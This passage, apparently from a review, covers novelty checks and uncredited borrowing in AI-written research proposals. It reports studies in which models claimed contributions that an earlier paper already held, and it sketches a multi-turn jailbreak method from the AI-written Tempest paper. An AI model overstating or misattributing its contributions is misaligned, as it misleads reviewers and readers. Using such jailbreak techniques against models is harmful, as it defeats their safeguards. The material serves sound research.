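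*OpenNovelty* (2026) reports running such a system on more than 500 highly rated ICLR submissions and publishing the results with quoted evidence. Quoting the evidence is a good safeguard because authors can check whether the earlier work contains their idea.

### Repetition in AI-written research

Language models may add to the repetition that these checks are meant to find. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written proposals and papers for uncredited borrowing. The experts found that 24% either matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step or combined large parts of several, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier authors.

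One proposal used the name "resonance graph" for a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard way to record the connections in a network. Experts in a previous study had rated this proposal without noticing its source, probably because nobody had asked them to look for one.

The study had no comparison group of human-written proposals, so it doesn't show that models borrow more than people do. Telling the experts to presume plagiarism may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points on the five-point scale. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the 24% is not an estimate for current models.

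Reusing an idea is harmless if the model credits it, but a model may fail to do so even when given the earlier paper. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a paper that already contained the central idea of the research proposal they were asked to write. In 137 of the 175 usable proposals, the model recognized that the paper was relevant, but it correctly credited the paper with the idea in only 61. In 71, the model claimed some other difference as its contribution, but the paper already covered 37 of those differences.

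Du and colleagues then tried to correct 240 proposals that claimed too much. Asking a model to revise its own text fixed 11.7% of them, and supplying the earlier paper raised this to 39.1%. Their method fixed 72.2%. In it, the model identifies each sentence that claims a contribution, links it to a passage in the earlier paper, and checks any remaining difference before editing. Human authors could follow the same procedure.

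AI systems are also writing jailbreak papers that reviewers accept. In 2025 the startup Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted *Tempest*, a paper produced by its system Zochi. Tempest conducts several branching conversations with a model and builds on any partial compliance. TAP had already searched a tree of prompts in 2023, and other researchers had published jailbreaks that work over several messages, so Tempest looks like a recombination of known techniques. Its acceptance is weak evidence that the attack was new, because the reviewers had no better way than anyone else to find every earlier version.
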